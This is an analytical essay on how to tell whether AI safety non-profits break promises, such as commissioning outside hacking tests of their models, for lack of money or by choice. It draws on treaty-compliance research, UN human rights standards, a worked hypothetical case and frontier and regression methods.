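The claim that AI safety groups are rich is now used against them politically. In November 2025 David Sacks, then President Trump's adviser on AI, argued that public distrust of AI was manufactured. He relied on research by Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who has mapped hundreds of groups that call for strict regulation of advanced AI or a halt to it. She traced much of their money to a small group of donors linked to effective altruism, including Moskovitz, Tallinn, the cryptocurrency founder Vitalik Buterin and the convicted fraudster Sam Bankman-Fried. Fortune (2025) reported that she calculated these donors had put more than $1 billion into studying or reducing the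 risk that AI destroys humanity. Her October 2026 tally was nearly $3 billion.

The Bull Moose Project, a political group, reported larger figures. It said a network of donors centred on Coefficient Giving had already spent $5.9 billion and publicly pledged another $37.8 billion. It also said the donors had given more than $611 million to candidates, political groups that don't disclose their donors, and AI safety organisations. *The Proxy Battle Over A.I. Policy Is Brewing*, a blog post, quotes the New York Post's coverage of the report and calls that coverage deceptive.

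The $611 million is about a tenth of the $5.9 billion, which probably includes a lot of giving unrelated to AI, since Coefficient Giving also funds work on global health and farm animals. Even the smaller figure combines donations to election candidates with grants to researchers. Quoting $5.9 billion as the budget for warning people about AI therefore overstates it several times over.

Weiss-Blatt's figures are closer to the subject, and they show that the field has had substantial support from a few people. But a total for many groups can't show whether a particular group could pay for a particular promise. CAIP, which pressed for strict regulation, was the kind of organisation she counts, and it ran out of money in the same year that Sacks cited her work. A total also combines grants tied to projects with unrestricted funds, and money already spent with money still in the bank. An analyst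 who wants *U* for one organisation in one year needs that organisation's accounts.

Concentrated funding can also make the poorest groups more vulnerable. If a handful of donors share advisers and read each other's assessments, one unfavourable judgement may cut a group off from most of its potential funding at once. CAIP had received several grants from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, a funder associated with Tallinn. But once its usual donors declined, Green-Lowe had to appeal to individuals with a month to go.

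Political work has attracted much more money since then. Leading the Future, a campaign group opposed to strict AI regulation, started with more than $100 million from donors including the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's Greg Brockman. According to *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026), the group had reported a quarter without new donations by October 2026, while the committees that support AI safety had become "a major funding force". *AI safety money floods into political races* (Curi, 2026) described the same change.

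The surge suggests that funders' reluctance to pay for open political work was not permanent. An advocacy group's claim that nobody would fund such work was much more believable in the spring of 2025 than it would be in December 2026. But this does not show that CAIP could have found the money if it had tried harder. The surge came a year after CAIP closed, and money raised to elect candidates does not necessarily pay for someone to explain a bill to congressional staff.

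### Too few people to give the money away

Some of the field's funders are now short of staff rather than money. Hazell (2026), in *What it's like to be an AI safety grantmaker*, estimated that perhaps 30 to 60 people worldwide made AI safety grants for a living. Together they directed hundreds of millions of dollars a year, and he expected this to pass $1 billion soon.

At $1 billion, each of them would have to place between $17 million and $33 million a year. If they made only $300,000 grants, each would have to approve between 56 and 111 a year, or one or two a week, and also read the applications they rejected. Twenty-eight grants of $36 million, the size of Redwood's, would use up the whole amount. A $36 million grant surely takes longer to assess than a $300,000 one, but probably not 120 times as long. So a funder with plenty of money and few staff has a practical reason to favour large,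 established organisations, even if it thinks just as highly of the small ones.

Coefficient Giving closed an open call for proposals because it didn't have enough staff to keep it open while spending more time finding people to start projects that nobody had proposed. That work takes far more staff time per dollar than its other grantmaking. *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* explained that Coefficient Giving would rather have had enough staff to do both. The pieces that describe this shortage also encourage people to become grantmakers, so they may exaggerate it. The closure is stronger evidence, because it was a loss for the funder as well as for applicants.

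Losing an open call can affect a small non-profit as much as if the funder had run out of money, because the non-profit must find another way to get the funder's attention. If it then doesn't run its safety test, its director can truthfully say there was no funding, even though the field's largest funder had about $1 billion to give.

Founders and experienced staff are scarce too. Coefficient Giving was looking for recruiters to work solely on finding founders, and offered $5,000 for a successful referral. It expected that the main difficulty would be getting enough qualified applicants, according to *Help us find founders for new AI safety projects*. In 2026 it also opened *Project Tailwind*, a call for people to take on "critical, unsolved problems that no one owns". Hiring managers likewise told MATS Research that there was a shortage of people who can supervise others. New grants may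 make that shortage worse if several rich non-profits compete for the same few managers.

But a shortage of people at the top of the field does not mean that smaller groups have enough money. Redwood might struggle to find a senior researcher in the same month that a three-person group struggles to pay its rent. An analyst can't conclude from "talent is the bottleneck" that the small group could afford its test, any more than they could infer the group's budget from Weiss-Blatt's total.

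Lightcone Commons is a new funding platform meant to save grantmakers time. Funders can rely on evaluators with good track records to examine applications and look for new projects, then split the cost of a grant with others who want to support it. By late 2026 its first round of grants had been decided. The platform could help small groups, since several funders can use one evaluator's work on an application.

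The platform also lets funders join and leave at any time without committing money in advance. This makes it easier for cautious donors to start giving, but it does little to help a director who needs to know in January whether the organisation can pay its safety engineer in October.

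## What evidence separates inability from unwillingness?

When a government breaks a treaty, outsiders also have to work out whether it couldn't comply or didn't want to. Scholars of international relations have debated this since the early 1990s, and most of the tests an analyst can apply to a non-profit have a counterpart in that debate or in human rights law.

### Why states break treaties

Chayes and Chayes (1993), in *On Compliance*, argued that governments seldom break treaties on purpose. They thought the more common causes were unclear wording, limited capacity, and the time that large social and economic changes take. Capacity matters most when a treaty requires a state to act rather than refrain from acting. Even the poorest state can refrain from testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere, but cutting sulphur dioxide by 30% is much harder. The gas comes from power stations and cars,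 so the government needs laws, detailed regulations, scientific advice and officials to enforce them.

One of their examples is the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty to protect the ozone layer. Its members had to report their annual consumption of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which destroy ozone. Four years after the signing, only about half had fully complied. Most of the others were developing countries, and a group of experts concluded that they lacked the knowledge and technical skill to collect the figures.

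Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, replied that a good record of compliance may only show that states sign easy treaties. They imagined a school board member who counts the mistakes at concerts in two districts, one of which has cut rehearsals by 75%. She finds no difference and decides that rehearsals are useless. But the orchestras that rehearse less may have switched to easier music. The equivalent of musical difficulty for a treaty is its depth, which Downs and colleagues defined as how far it makes states depart from what they would have done anyway. The Montreal Protocol looks shallow by this measure, since most of the cuts in CFC emissions came before states ratified it.

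Deeper treaties make cheating more tempting. In one model of a tariff agreement between two states, the threat of two rounds of retaliation is enough to hold both sides to a 5% cut, but even the threat of permanent retaliation can't hold them to a cut of more than about 37%.

Downs and colleagues also described violations that a lack of capacity can't easily explain. Under a 1920s naval treaty, Japan built a battleship 95% heavier than it had announced. Rich countries were often the main violators of international fishing limits, although they could have paid to monitor their catches. For more than two decades, oil tankers discharged between three and thirty times the legal limit of oil at sea. New rules then required tankers to have separate ballast tanks, and ports could detain a ship without the right certificate, which cost its owner about $20,000 a day. Compliance became almost perfect,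 although the tanks were expensive and left less room for cargo. Inspectors can also check a tank more easily than a discharge in mid-ocean, so the penalty may not fully explain the improvement.

If Chayes and Chayes's account applies to AI non-profits, the poorest groups should break the most promises, especially technically demanding ones, and money or advice should close the gaps. If Downs and colleagues' account applies, gaps should appear wherever a group benefits from breaking a promise, even if the group is rich, and they should close when someone checks and can penalise breaches. A perfect record would mean little until the analyst knew how much the promises had changed the group's behaviour, since a group that has always published its training data gives up nothing by promising to publish it.

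The analogy is inexact because Downs and colleagues were mainly concerned with agreements in which each state gains by cheating while the others comply. A non-profit that skips a safety test mostly saves money, though it also keeps its donors' trust until someone notices.

Unclear wording is hard to interpret as evidence too. Chayes and Chayes treated it as a source of honest disagreement, but an article about business schools on Social Science Space (2015) suggested that it can also encourage symbolic policies, because staff who find a demand vague expect nobody to discover that they have ignored it.

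Later evidence doesn't settle the dispute. In *Mind the Gap*, Cole (2015) found that countries with more effective bureaucracies complied better with a major treaty on civil and political rights. But under the 1999 Gothenburg Protocol, an agreement on air pollution, greater political capacity had no positive effect on compliance. In *The will and the way*, Anaya-Muñoz and Murdie (2022) studied capacity and willingness together, and a summary of their findings on OpenGlobalRights describes the two as "jointly necessary" for compliance with human rights norms. If that also holds for non-profits, a grant to a group that lacks both would remove only one of the obstacles.

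### Who has to prove a lack of resources?

Chayes and Chayes described limited capacity as a kind of legal defence that a state offers to excuse an apparent breach. Human rights law has developed a way to judge that defence. Article 2(1) of the *International Covenant on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights*, a 1966 United Nations treaty, requires each state to take steps "to the maximum of its available resources" towards fully realising rights such as housing, health care and education. Poor states don't have to achieve all this at once, so a government could try to plead poverty indefinitely.

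The UN committee that monitors the treaty limited this excuse in *General comment No. 3* (1990). It said that every state has a minimum core of duties, including essential food, basic health care, shelter and basic education. A state that blames a lack of resources for failing in these duties must show that it made every effort to use all the resources it had to meet them as a priority. Even a state that clearly lacks the money must still monitor how far it is falling short, plan improvements, and protect its most vulnerable people through relatively cheap programmes.

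The committee went further in *An evaluation of the obligation to take steps* (2007), a statement about how it would handle complaints under a proposed new procedure. If a state has taken no steps at all, or has moved backwards, the burden of proof falls on the state. When a state blames limited resources for a backward step, the committee considers:

- the country's level of development;
- how serious the alleged breach is, and whether it affects the minimum core;
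- whether the country is in a recession;
- other serious claims on its resources, such as a natural disaster or a war;
- whether it looked for low-cost options;
- whether it sought outside help, or refused offers of help without sufficient reason.

The committee counts outside help among a state's available resources. If the same rule applied to non-profits, one that turned down a grant for its safety test would have trouble arguing that it couldn't afford the test.

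One practical reason to put the same burden on non-profits is that they have the figures. An outsider can rarely find out what a promise would have cost (*k*), how much unrestricted money was available (*U*), or how much the organisation allocated (*a*). Harbour Commons could answer most questions about its missing test with one page listing the testers' quotation, its unrestricted funds in October, what it bought instead, and the funders it asked for help. If it publishes nothing, the analyst can't conclude that the director had the money, but doesn't have to accept the excuse either.

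The rule needs some adjustment for non-profits, though. A non-profit can't raise taxes as a state can, and most of its promises are voluntary, whereas the treaty legally binds states. A demanding standard of proof might therefore lead a non-profit to promise less. Compiling the proof also takes staff time, which a poor organisation may not have. No treaty lists a non-profit's core duties, either. The committee leaves states some freedom to choose policies that suit their circumstances, and a small charity probably deserves at least as much.

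### Six tests

An analyst can apply the following tests without knowing what the director was thinking. Each can mislead, so it's better to use several.

#### Did the organisation keep its cheap promises?

Publishing a list of funders costs almost nothing. If an organisation breaks inexpensive promises like this one as well as expensive ones, a shortage of money can't be the whole explanation. If it breaks only the expensive ones, a shortage of money becomes a more likely cause. The UN committee uses similar reasoning when it says that states should introduce equal pay for women immediately, because some duties don't need much money.

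But a promise that costs little can still demand skill or attention, as with the missing CFC reports. Creamer and Simmons found that institutional capacity, as well as commitment to human rights, affected whether governments filed the reports they owed under the Convention against Torture. A five-person group without an administrator might likewise miss the deadline for a one-page report.

Keeping easy promises isn't strong evidence of good intentions. OpenGlobalRights warns that governing elites may adopt the easier human rights commitments without seriously trying to change what happens in practice. A non-profit AI organisation could do the same.

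#### What share of its unrestricted funds did it spend on the promise?

In the first version of the Harbour Commons story, the organisation spent $40,000 preparing its model for the test. That is 13% of its unrestricted funds if they totalled $300,000, but 44% if they totalled $90,000. The same spending suggests a much greater effort in the second case.

The share of unrestricted funds spent on a promise also depends on how much the promise costs. An organisation with $300,000 in unrestricted funds spends only 1% of them to keep a $3,000 promise in full. The analyst should therefore also calculate *a*/*k*, the share of the promise's cost that the organisation covered, which is 100% for the $3,000 promise and 22% for the $180,000 test.

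Neither ratio captures unpaid overtime or donated computing. Both can make an organisation look careless when it has just paid for an emergency, such as a lawsuit or a break-in. The UN committee's question about other serious claims on a state's resources can help identify such cases.

#### Did it disclose the gap and ask for help?

A group that lacks money has a reason to say so, because someone might pay, while a group that has the money but prefers to spend it elsewhere gains little by drawing attention to the gap. A request for money is more believable when it is early and specific. A director who asks in June for $90,000 to complete an October test has a more credible claim than one who first mentions a shortage in December, after a journalist calls.

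However, honest organisations also have reasons not to disclose a shortage of money. An admission may frighten donors, and charities already feel pressure to understate what their work costs. A director may have asked several funders privately and been refused, leaving no public record. But claiming a shortage is also easy, so some directors may do it to excuse a choice they have already made.

#### Did it reduce the promise to fit its resources?

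If an organisation loses a donor and announces, before the deadline, that it will test its model for one kind of attack instead of five, that is some evidence that it meant to keep its word. Leaving the original promise on its website and doing nothing gives no such evidence. The reduced test resembles the low-cost options that the UN committee expects states to look for.

Smaller promises are easier to keep, so a group that repeatedly reduces its promises can build up an excellent record while testing less and less. The analyst needs a copy of the original promise to notice the reduction.

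Organisations may also promise little for reasons that have nothing to do with money. *Decoupling in a Different Way* (Desai, 2026) studied community policing at a nationwide panel of law enforcement agencies. Agencies that used the practice more were more likely to have a formal policy on it, but the link was weaker among those facing competing outside pressures. Desai attributes this to agencies avoiding formal policies to keep expectations low and preserve their freedom to change or abandon the practice. A non-profit that withdraws a written promise may therefore still be doing what it promised, while making it easier to stop.

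#### What did similar organisations manage?

If other groups with similar money, staff and access kept the same promise, a lack of resources is a less convincing excuse. If none of them did, keeping it probably took more resources than an organisation of that size has.

Similar groups are hard to find. Two non-profits with the same budget may differ greatly in donated computing time or in access to unreleased models. The groups that made the promise may also be those that expected to keep it easily, which is the selection problem that Downs and colleagues identified in treaties. Organisations may also copy each other. Creamer and Simmons found that a government's reporting depended heavily on what neighbouring countries did. If every small AI group skips outside testing because the others do, they can all appear unable to do it. Statistical versions of this comparison can adjust for several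 kinds of capacity at once, but they need more than the three or four close matches an analyst is likely to find.

#### What happened when money arrived?

The most direct test is whether an organisation closes the gap soon after receiving a large unrestricted grant. If it does, it probably lacked money before, but if the gap remains, something else was also in the way. The Montreal Protocol was the first treaty whose members agreed to give developing countries significant help with the extra costs of complying. In principle, such help can reveal which countries had been held back by cost.

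An analyst can easily check too soon whether an organisation has kept its promise. Chayes and Chayes warned that a snapshot of compliance can mislead while states are still adjusting, and a non-profit may need five months to hire an engineer. New money may also be restricted to other purposes.

Funding often brings scrutiny. A funder who pays for a safety programme will probably ask how it is going, and the organisation may act because of the question rather than the grant. The clearest evidence would come from a case where the funding changed but the scrutiny stayed the same.

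### Kelley's covariation model

Several of these tests rely on comparisons from the psychologist Harold Kelley's 1967 covariation model of attribution. Kelley proposed that people explain behaviour by looking for what varies with it, using three kinds of information. Consensus is whether other people behave the same way. Distinctiveness is whether the person behaves this way only in response to one thing. Consistency is whether the person responds to that thing in the same way each time.

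Suppose Ana complains about a restaurant. The cause is probably Ana if she complains on every visit, complains about every other restaurant too, and nobody else complains about this one. The cause is probably the restaurant if everyone complains about it, and Ana complains every time she eats there but rarely complains about others. If she has complained only once in twenty visits, something probably went wrong that evening.

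Comparing a non-profit with similar organisations shows whether they fail in the same way (consensus). Its record on other promises, especially cheap ones, shows whether the failure is specific to this promise (distinctiveness), and its record from year to year shows whether the failure recurs (consistency). New funding shows whether the gap varies with money. Suppose Harbour Commons fails every year to run an expensive test it promised. If most similar groups also fail to run it, and Harbour Commons keeps its other promises, the test is probably too expensive. If similar groups manage it, and Harbour Commons breaks its cheap promises every year too, the cause probably lies inside Harbour Commons.

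But a cause inside Harbour Commons could be either a director who doesn't care or incompetent management. Both indifferent and badly run groups will break promises that others keep, including inexpensive ones, year after year. The analyst can't tell them apart using Kelley's three comparisons and needs evidence of effort, such as what the organisation spent, whether it asked for help and whether it tried a smaller version of what it promised.

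### Evidence from ordinary non-profits

Bromley and colleagues surveyed 200 charities and found only a weak link between financial hardship and unused strategic plans. They also examined hardship in combination with other conditions, using qualitative comparative analysis, a method for samples too small for ordinary regression. Researchers record whether each organisation has certain characteristics, then identify which combinations go with an outcome. The method doesn't prove that a combination caused the outcome.

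| Characteristic | Plan not implemented (24) | Plan in routine use (49) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Planned at regular intervals | 38% | 69% |
| Had a new leader | 50% | 31% |
| Saw planning as a normal management tool | 4% | 22% |

A new director combined with a planning process that involved few people was linked to unused plans. So was financial distress at an older organisation that planned irregularly and without much staff involvement. The director of a choral group said that the economic downturn "threw a wrench in how the plan was going". Yet financial distress was also linked to plans being used when it was combined with wide participation and leaders who saw planning as a normal part of management. Bromley and colleagues suggested that these organisations might have used their plans to look for a way out of financial distress.

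These combinations cover few organisations. The one with a new director covers 21% of the unused plans, or about five charities. The combination of hardship and a managerial outlook covers 14% of the plans in use, or about seven charities. Even so, they are a reason to ask who wrote a promise and whether the people who would have to carry it out were involved. A safety plan that a director wrote alone to satisfy a funder may have been unlikely to be used even in a good year.

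Brandtner (2021), in *Decoupling Under Scrutiny*, examined whether accountability makes charities' public statements more accurate. For non-profits in a large US metropolitan area, he compared survey answers about management practices with about five million words from the organisations' websites. Charities with more professional management, and those that evaluated their work, were less likely to embellish their practices. But mismatches remained frequent, and ratings led charities to play down practices they did use. *Managing the Magic*, a conference paper on US charities, likewise argued that organisations facing a controversial reform often understate how far they have complied.

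Accountability therefore seems to help in some forms and distort in others. Brandtner studied management methods rather than promises with deadlines, and both of his sources came from the charities themselves, so his study can't show how often organisations break promises. It does show that a website is weak evidence of what a non-profit does. An AI group's website could omit a safety practice that its staff follow, or advertise one that they have abandoned.

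### The six tests applied to Harbour Commons

In another hypothetical version of its first year, Harbour Commons has $300,000 in unrestricted funds after rent and other shared costs. In January it promises to pay for an outside hacking test ($180,000), remove personal information from its training data ($100,000), and publish a full record of where the data came from ($90,000). It also promises to name its funders and to answer reports of security flaws within a week.

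By October the organisation has spent $190,000 cleaning the data and publishing the record. It has spent the other $110,000 on a longer training run, and it releases the model without the hacking test.

| Test | What the analyst finds | Points to |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cheap promises | It named its funders and answered flaw reports on time | Capacity, weakly |
| Share of funds | 63% went to the three promises together, but nothing to the test | Unclear |
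| Disclosure and help | It told nobody about the gap, and asked donors for computing money but not test money | Priorities |
| Smaller promise | The testers offered a shorter test for $95,000, and the director declined | Priorities |
| Similar organisations | Three of five comparable groups paid for an outside test | Priorities, weakly |
| New money | It received an unrestricted $200,000 in November and finished the full test in February | Capacity |

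It is better to judge a broken promise by adding its cost to the cost of the promises the organisation kept than by checking each promise alone. Harbour Commons could afford any one of its three expensive promises but not all three, so an analyst who checked them one at a time would blame any gap on priorities. The broken promise would have cost $180,000 and those it kept cost $190,000, which together is $70,000 more than it had. If Harbour Commons had kept only its promise to clean the data, it could still have afforded either of the other two, so a lack of money would have excused one broken promise but not two.

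The $70,000 shortage doesn't explain why the director dropped the hacking test, because dropping the record instead would have brought the total down to $280,000. Under the UN committee's rule that core duties come first, the director would have had to pay for the most important promise before the others. Many people would choose the hacking test as the most important, though someone whose medical history was in the training data might choose differently.

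The rejected offer is the strongest evidence about the director's priorities. After keeping two promises, Harbour Commons had $110,000 left, enough to pay for the shorter test with $15,000 to spare. The director could also have kept the $110,000 and looked for the missing $70,000, but spent the money on training instead.

The organisation completed the test in February, after receiving a large gift, which seems to suggest that a lack of money had caused the delay. That evidence would be weaker if a journalist had asked about the missing test a week before the gift arrived, because the analyst couldn't tell whether the money or the scrutiny had led the director to act.

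The evidence suggests that a shortage of money forced Harbour Commons to break one of its three promises, and that the director's priorities determined which one it was and why not even the shorter test took place. If the director knew the costs and the budget in January, making all three promises was also overpromising, although making any one of them alone would not have been. If the director had announced the $70,000 shortage in June, asked donors to cover it and, when they refused, bought the shorter test, Harbour Commons would still have broken its original promise, but most of the evidence would point to a lack of capacity.

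## How can capacity be controlled for in numbers?

Three of the five groups that resembled Harbour Commons paid for an outside test. That was weak evidence, partly because the sample was small and the analyst had to decide which groups counted as similar. An analyst with figures on many organisations can adjust for capacity more systematically. They can compare each organisation with the best that others have done on the same resources, estimate how results usually vary with resources, or track what happens when funding changes. Researchers developed these methods for countries, colleges and charities.

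### The performance frontier

The UN treaty on economic and social rights requires each state to use the maximum of its available resources. It doesn't specify what a country with a given income should achieve, and states have had a lot of freedom to set their own targets. *Measuring the Progressive Realization of Human Rights Obligations* (Fukuda-Parr, Lawson-Remer and Randolph, 2008) proposed basing the targets on other countries' records instead. This method became the Social and Economic Rights Fulfillment (SERF) Index, and *SERF Index Methodology* (Randolph, Badenhorst and colleagues, 2025) describes the current version.

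The index covers food, education, health, housing and work. For the right to food in poorer countries, it uses the share of children under five who are not stunted, meaning unusually short for their age. The researchers estimate how high that share could be in three steps:

1. They plot the share against income per person for every country and year since 1990 that has data.
2. They sort incomes into narrow bands and pick out the best result in each band.
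3. They fit a curve through these best results.

The curve is the performance frontier, the best that countries have managed at each level of income. The researchers leave out countries that were in a civil war. They use pre-collapse income for former Soviet states whose incomes collapsed for a few years. Clinics and schools can survive a temporary fall in income, so such a country might otherwise seem to have achieved a great deal with very little. A non-profit that lost its main donor last month could give the same false impression if it was still using last year's money to keep its promises.

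A country's score is:

*S* = 100 × (actual − minimum) ÷ (frontier − minimum)

In India in 2022, 68.3% of young children were not stunted. Income per person was $8,545, adjusted for local prices, and the frontier at that income is 95.3%. Dividing 68.3 by 95.3 would give India a score of 72%. But the worst result on record, from Bangladesh in 1991, was 26%, so a country could probably reach that level without trying. Subtracting 26 from both figures before dividing gives 42.3 ÷ 69.3, or 61%. The researchers set the minimum at zero for services that depend heavily on the government, such as primary schooling.

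#### Rich countries

Above an income of about $16,000 per person, the stunting frontier is flat, because richer countries have done no better than the best countries at that income. Egypt's income was slightly above $16,000 and Malaysia's was about twice as high, yet 79.6% of Egyptian children and 78.1% of Malaysian children were not stunted. Under the formula alone, the two countries would get almost the same score.

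Randolph and colleagues therefore deduct a penalty that grows with a country's spare income and shrinks as it approaches the frontier. Malaysia loses about nine points. A country that scored 95% but had ten times the income it needed would drop to 85%. These examples fit the following formula:

final score = 100 × (*S* ÷ 100)^*r*, where *r* is the square root of (actual income ÷ income needed)

A country on the frontier keeps its full score, however rich it is, because its *S* is 100, so *S*/100 is 1, and 1 raised to any power is 1.

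The researchers also compare a country's income with the income it needed for its results. In their example, a country with $20,200 per person has 86.4% of its children free from stunting, but the frontier reaches that level at $2,400, so the country has 8.4 times the necessary income. The equivalent for a non-profit is to compare its funding with the least that any other group has needed to keep as many promises.

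#### Current use

The Human Rights Measurement Initiative (HRMI) uses the SERF method to score about 200 countries. *Methodology Handbook* (Randolph, Kehoe Rowden and colleagues, 2025) explains that HRMI also publishes a score that compares every country with the best result possible at any income. For stunting, the best possible result is 97.5% of children not stunted, because about 2.5% of children who are growing normally are short enough to be counted as stunted. India scores 59.2% on this measure, close to its income-adjusted score of 61%, but the difference is much larger for very poor countries. HRMI also has a stricter set of indicators for rich countries, because getting children into primary school is no longer much of a test for them. For the same reason, publishing a list of funders would be a poor test of a non-profit with $40 million.

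HRMI's Rights Tracker website labels scores below 75% "very bad" and states that "There is no reason for any country to score this low." Devex's *Measuring human rights fulfilment* makes a similar argument by comparing two African countries. Gambia had a primary school enrolment rate of 81% with an income of $1,900 per person, while Tanzania's rate was above 94% with an income of $1,600.

That comparison shows that income can't be the whole explanation, but it doesn't show that Gambia's government was unwilling, because Gambia may have had fewer trained teachers or larger debts. Randolph, Badenhorst and Stewart (2021) found that Pacific countries could substantially improve people's enjoyment of these rights without becoming richer. They may well be right, but a clinic on a remote island needs a nurse even if it has few patients, so the same income may buy less there. Small non-profits have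 the same difficulty with the fixed cost of a safety test.

### An example with two non-profits

Suppose two invented organisations, A and B, have each made 20 commitments. A has $1.5 million and keeps 6 commitments, for a raw score of 30%. B has $40 million and keeps 12, for a raw score of 60%.

Now suppose the best organisation with about $1.5 million kept 8 commitments, and the best with about $40 million kept 18. Measured against these peers, A scores 6 ÷ 8, or 75%, and B scores 12 ÷ 18, or 67%, so A now ranks above B.

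| Benchmark | A | B | Ahead |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All 20 commitments | 30% | 60% | B |
| Best peers keep 8 and 18 | 75% | 67% | A |
| Best peers keep 9 and 18 | 67% | 67% | Neither |
| Best peers keep 12 and 18 | 50% | 67% | B |
| Best peers keep 8 and 18, with a minimum of 4 | 50% | 57% | B |

A's lead depends on a single organisation. If A's best peer had kept one more promise, A and B would have tied, and if it had kept 12, B would be ahead again.

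The bottom row of the table uses a SERF-style minimum. Suppose any group would keep 4 of the 20 commitments without trying, such as a commitment to name its directors on its website. A then gets credit for 2 out of a possible 4, and B for 8 out of a possible 14. With a minimum of 3 they would tie at 60%, and with a minimum of 2 A would lead. No minimum is obviously correct, so an analyst who already favoured one group could pick the minimum that helped that group.

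If another group had kept 18 commitments with $20 million, B would have twice the money it needed, and SERF's penalty for spare income would lower B's score from 67% to 56%.

All these scores give a hacking test and a list of funders the same weight. Comparing A with B is also fair only if they promised equally difficult things, which is unlikely when organisations write their own promises.

### Data envelopment and stochastic frontiers

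SERF measures resources with a single number, while data envelopment analysis (DEA) can handle several kinds of resources at once, such as money, staff and computing power. DEA gives each organisation a score from 0 to 1, where 1 means it is among the most efficient of its peers.

Suppose organisation P keeps 8 commitments with $1 million and ten staff, Q keeps 8 with $2 million and five staff, and R keeps 6 with $2 million and ten staff. P and Q both score 1, because P uses the least money and Q uses the fewest staff. An even mixture of P and Q would keep 8 commitments with $1.5 million and 7.5 staff, which is 75% of R's resources, so R scores 0.75.

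In another version of the method, the analyst assumes that organisations can shrink without losing efficiency. The mixture could then keep 6 commitments with 56% of R's resources, and R's score drops to 0.56. That assumption is doubtful for safety tests, which cost a small organisation about as much as a large one.

Jessica Berrett's literature review in the Journal of Public and Nonprofit Affairs (2025) lists 13 studies that used DEA. One compared colleges' spending on teaching, academic support and student services with their graduation rates, then used regression to test whether public funding was linked to efficiency. It found no link at non-profit colleges and a negative one at public colleges. Another study compared the staff, volunteers and founding dates of food banks in 13 European countries with the amount of food they distributed and the number of people who received it.

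DEA treats the whole distance from the frontier as inefficiency, even if part of it arose because R's office flooded or the analyst miscounted R's promises. Stochastic frontier analysis is a form of regression that separates inefficiency from luck and measurement error. The analyst must assume how luck and inefficiency vary between organisations, and with few organisations the results can depend heavily on those assumptions. Neither method measures willingness, because an inefficient organisation may be sincere but badly run.

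### Regression with a measure of capacity

A frontier compares an organisation with the best of its peers, while ordinary regression compares it with what is typical. The analyst might collect data on many non-profits and fit an equation like this:

share of commitments kept = constant + *b* × funds + *c* × staff + *d* × outside scrutiny + remainder

Here *b* is the change in the share of commitments kept associated with one more unit of funding, with staff and scrutiny held constant. The remainder is an organisation's actual share minus the share the equation predicts. If a typical group with A's resources and scrutiny kept 4 of 20 commitments, or 20%, A's remainder would be +10 percentage points. A did well by this standard, although its best peer kept 8.

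The remainder after a regression controls for capacity is an unreliable measure of will, because it also includes everything else the analyst left out, such as luck, the quality of management and the difficulty of the promises. Political scientists have mostly used regression to answer the more general question of whether capacity affects compliance at all.

#### European law

*Obstinate and Inefficient* (Börzel, Hofmann and colleagues, 2010) examines why some members of the European Union break its laws more often than others, using data on more than 6,300 violations. An earlier version, *Recalcitrance, Inefficiency, and Support for European Integration* (Börzel, Dudziak and colleagues, 2007), gives the period as 1978 to 1999. The study tested explanations based on enforcement (states disobey when they can get away with it), management (they lack the capacity to comply) and legitimacy (they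 don't accept the rules).

A combination of enforcement and management explained the violations best. Powerful states were the most likely to break the law, and small states with efficient bureaucracies complied best. Capacity mattered among powerful states too. Italy had about as much political power as the United Kingdom but a much less efficient bureaucracy, and it complied much less. The 2007 version found the same contrast between Germany and France.

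Nobody seems to have tested whether non-profits behave in the same way. If they do, large groups that donors can't easily punish would break the most promises, and small, well-run groups would break the fewest. A larger budget would then help an organisation keep its promises by paying for staff, but also weaken its incentive to keep them by making the loss of any one donor matter less. A regression that included only the budget would mix these two effects.

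Counting violations works reasonably well for EU members because they are mostly subject to the same laws. According to Finke's review of *Why Noncompliance*, Börzel's later book, Börzel says that members nearly always obey nearly all of these laws. Non-profits choose their own promises, so ten broken ones could come from a list of 12 or 200. An analyst should use the share of promises broken rather than the number.

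#### Human rights

Cole used two-stage regression to test whether countries broke the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights because they were unable to comply rather than unwilling. Researchers often use such models when countries choose something that may be related to the outcome, such as whether to join a treaty. In one common form, the first stage predicts that choice from other facts about the country, and the second uses the prediction in place of the choice. This can reduce the bias that arises if the countries that join would have behaved well anyway.

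He found that states with more effective bureaucracies complied better with provisions on civil and political rights and with those that protect people from physical abuse by the state. A study that measured capacity only by national wealth might have missed this. Similarly, an analyst who controls only for a non-profit's budget may miss that it has no administrator.

Cole concluded that non-compliance is often inadvertent. That seems plausible, but governments decide how much to invest in their bureaucracies, so a weak bureaucracy is not always an accident.

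#### When money and will depend on each other

The equation above adds the effects of money to those of everything else. If Anaya-Muñoz and Murdie are right that compliance improves only when a state has both capacity and willingness, the analyst should include a term that multiplies the two.

Suppose ten groups each receive enough money for five more tests. Five want to run the tests and complete all of them, while the other five run none. A simple regression would estimate that the money produced an average of 2.5 extra tests per group, which describes none of them. To tell the two kinds of group apart, the analyst would need a separate measure of willingness, which is hard to observe.

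### Before and after a change in funding

Suppose five non-profits receive large unrestricted grants, and the share of commitments they keep rises from 30% to 55% over two years. The grants may not explain the whole rise, because testing may also have become cheaper or journalists may have started asking questions. Börzel's *Why Noncompliance* describes a general improvement of this kind, in which violations of EU law have declined since the 1990s even though the EU was adding members and laws.

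A comparison group helps to separate the effect of the grants from a general trend. If five similar non-profits received no grants and went from 35% to 45%, the estimated effect of the grants is the difference between the two changes:

(55 − 30) − (45 − 35) = 15 percentage points

This method is called difference-in-differences. It compares each organisation with its own past, so lasting differences between organisations, such as one having a more conscientious director, mostly cancel out.

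The analyst has to assume that both sets of organisations would have improved equally without the grants. Nobody can observe that, but researchers can check whether the two sets followed parallel trends before the grants. *Effects of student human rights ordinances on mental health*, a South Korean study of rules that came into force at different times, found parallel trends before the rules for only one outcome, suicidal thoughts among girls. When the researchers allowed for possible differences in trends, the effects that had been statistically significant no longer were.

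The same problem is likely with non-profits, because funders look for organisations that are already improving. If the five funded groups had been gaining 5 points a year more than the others before the grants, that trend alone would account for 10 of the 15 points. Random assignment, as in the US government's experiment with capacity grants, avoids this problem, but few funders are willing to choose grantees by lottery.

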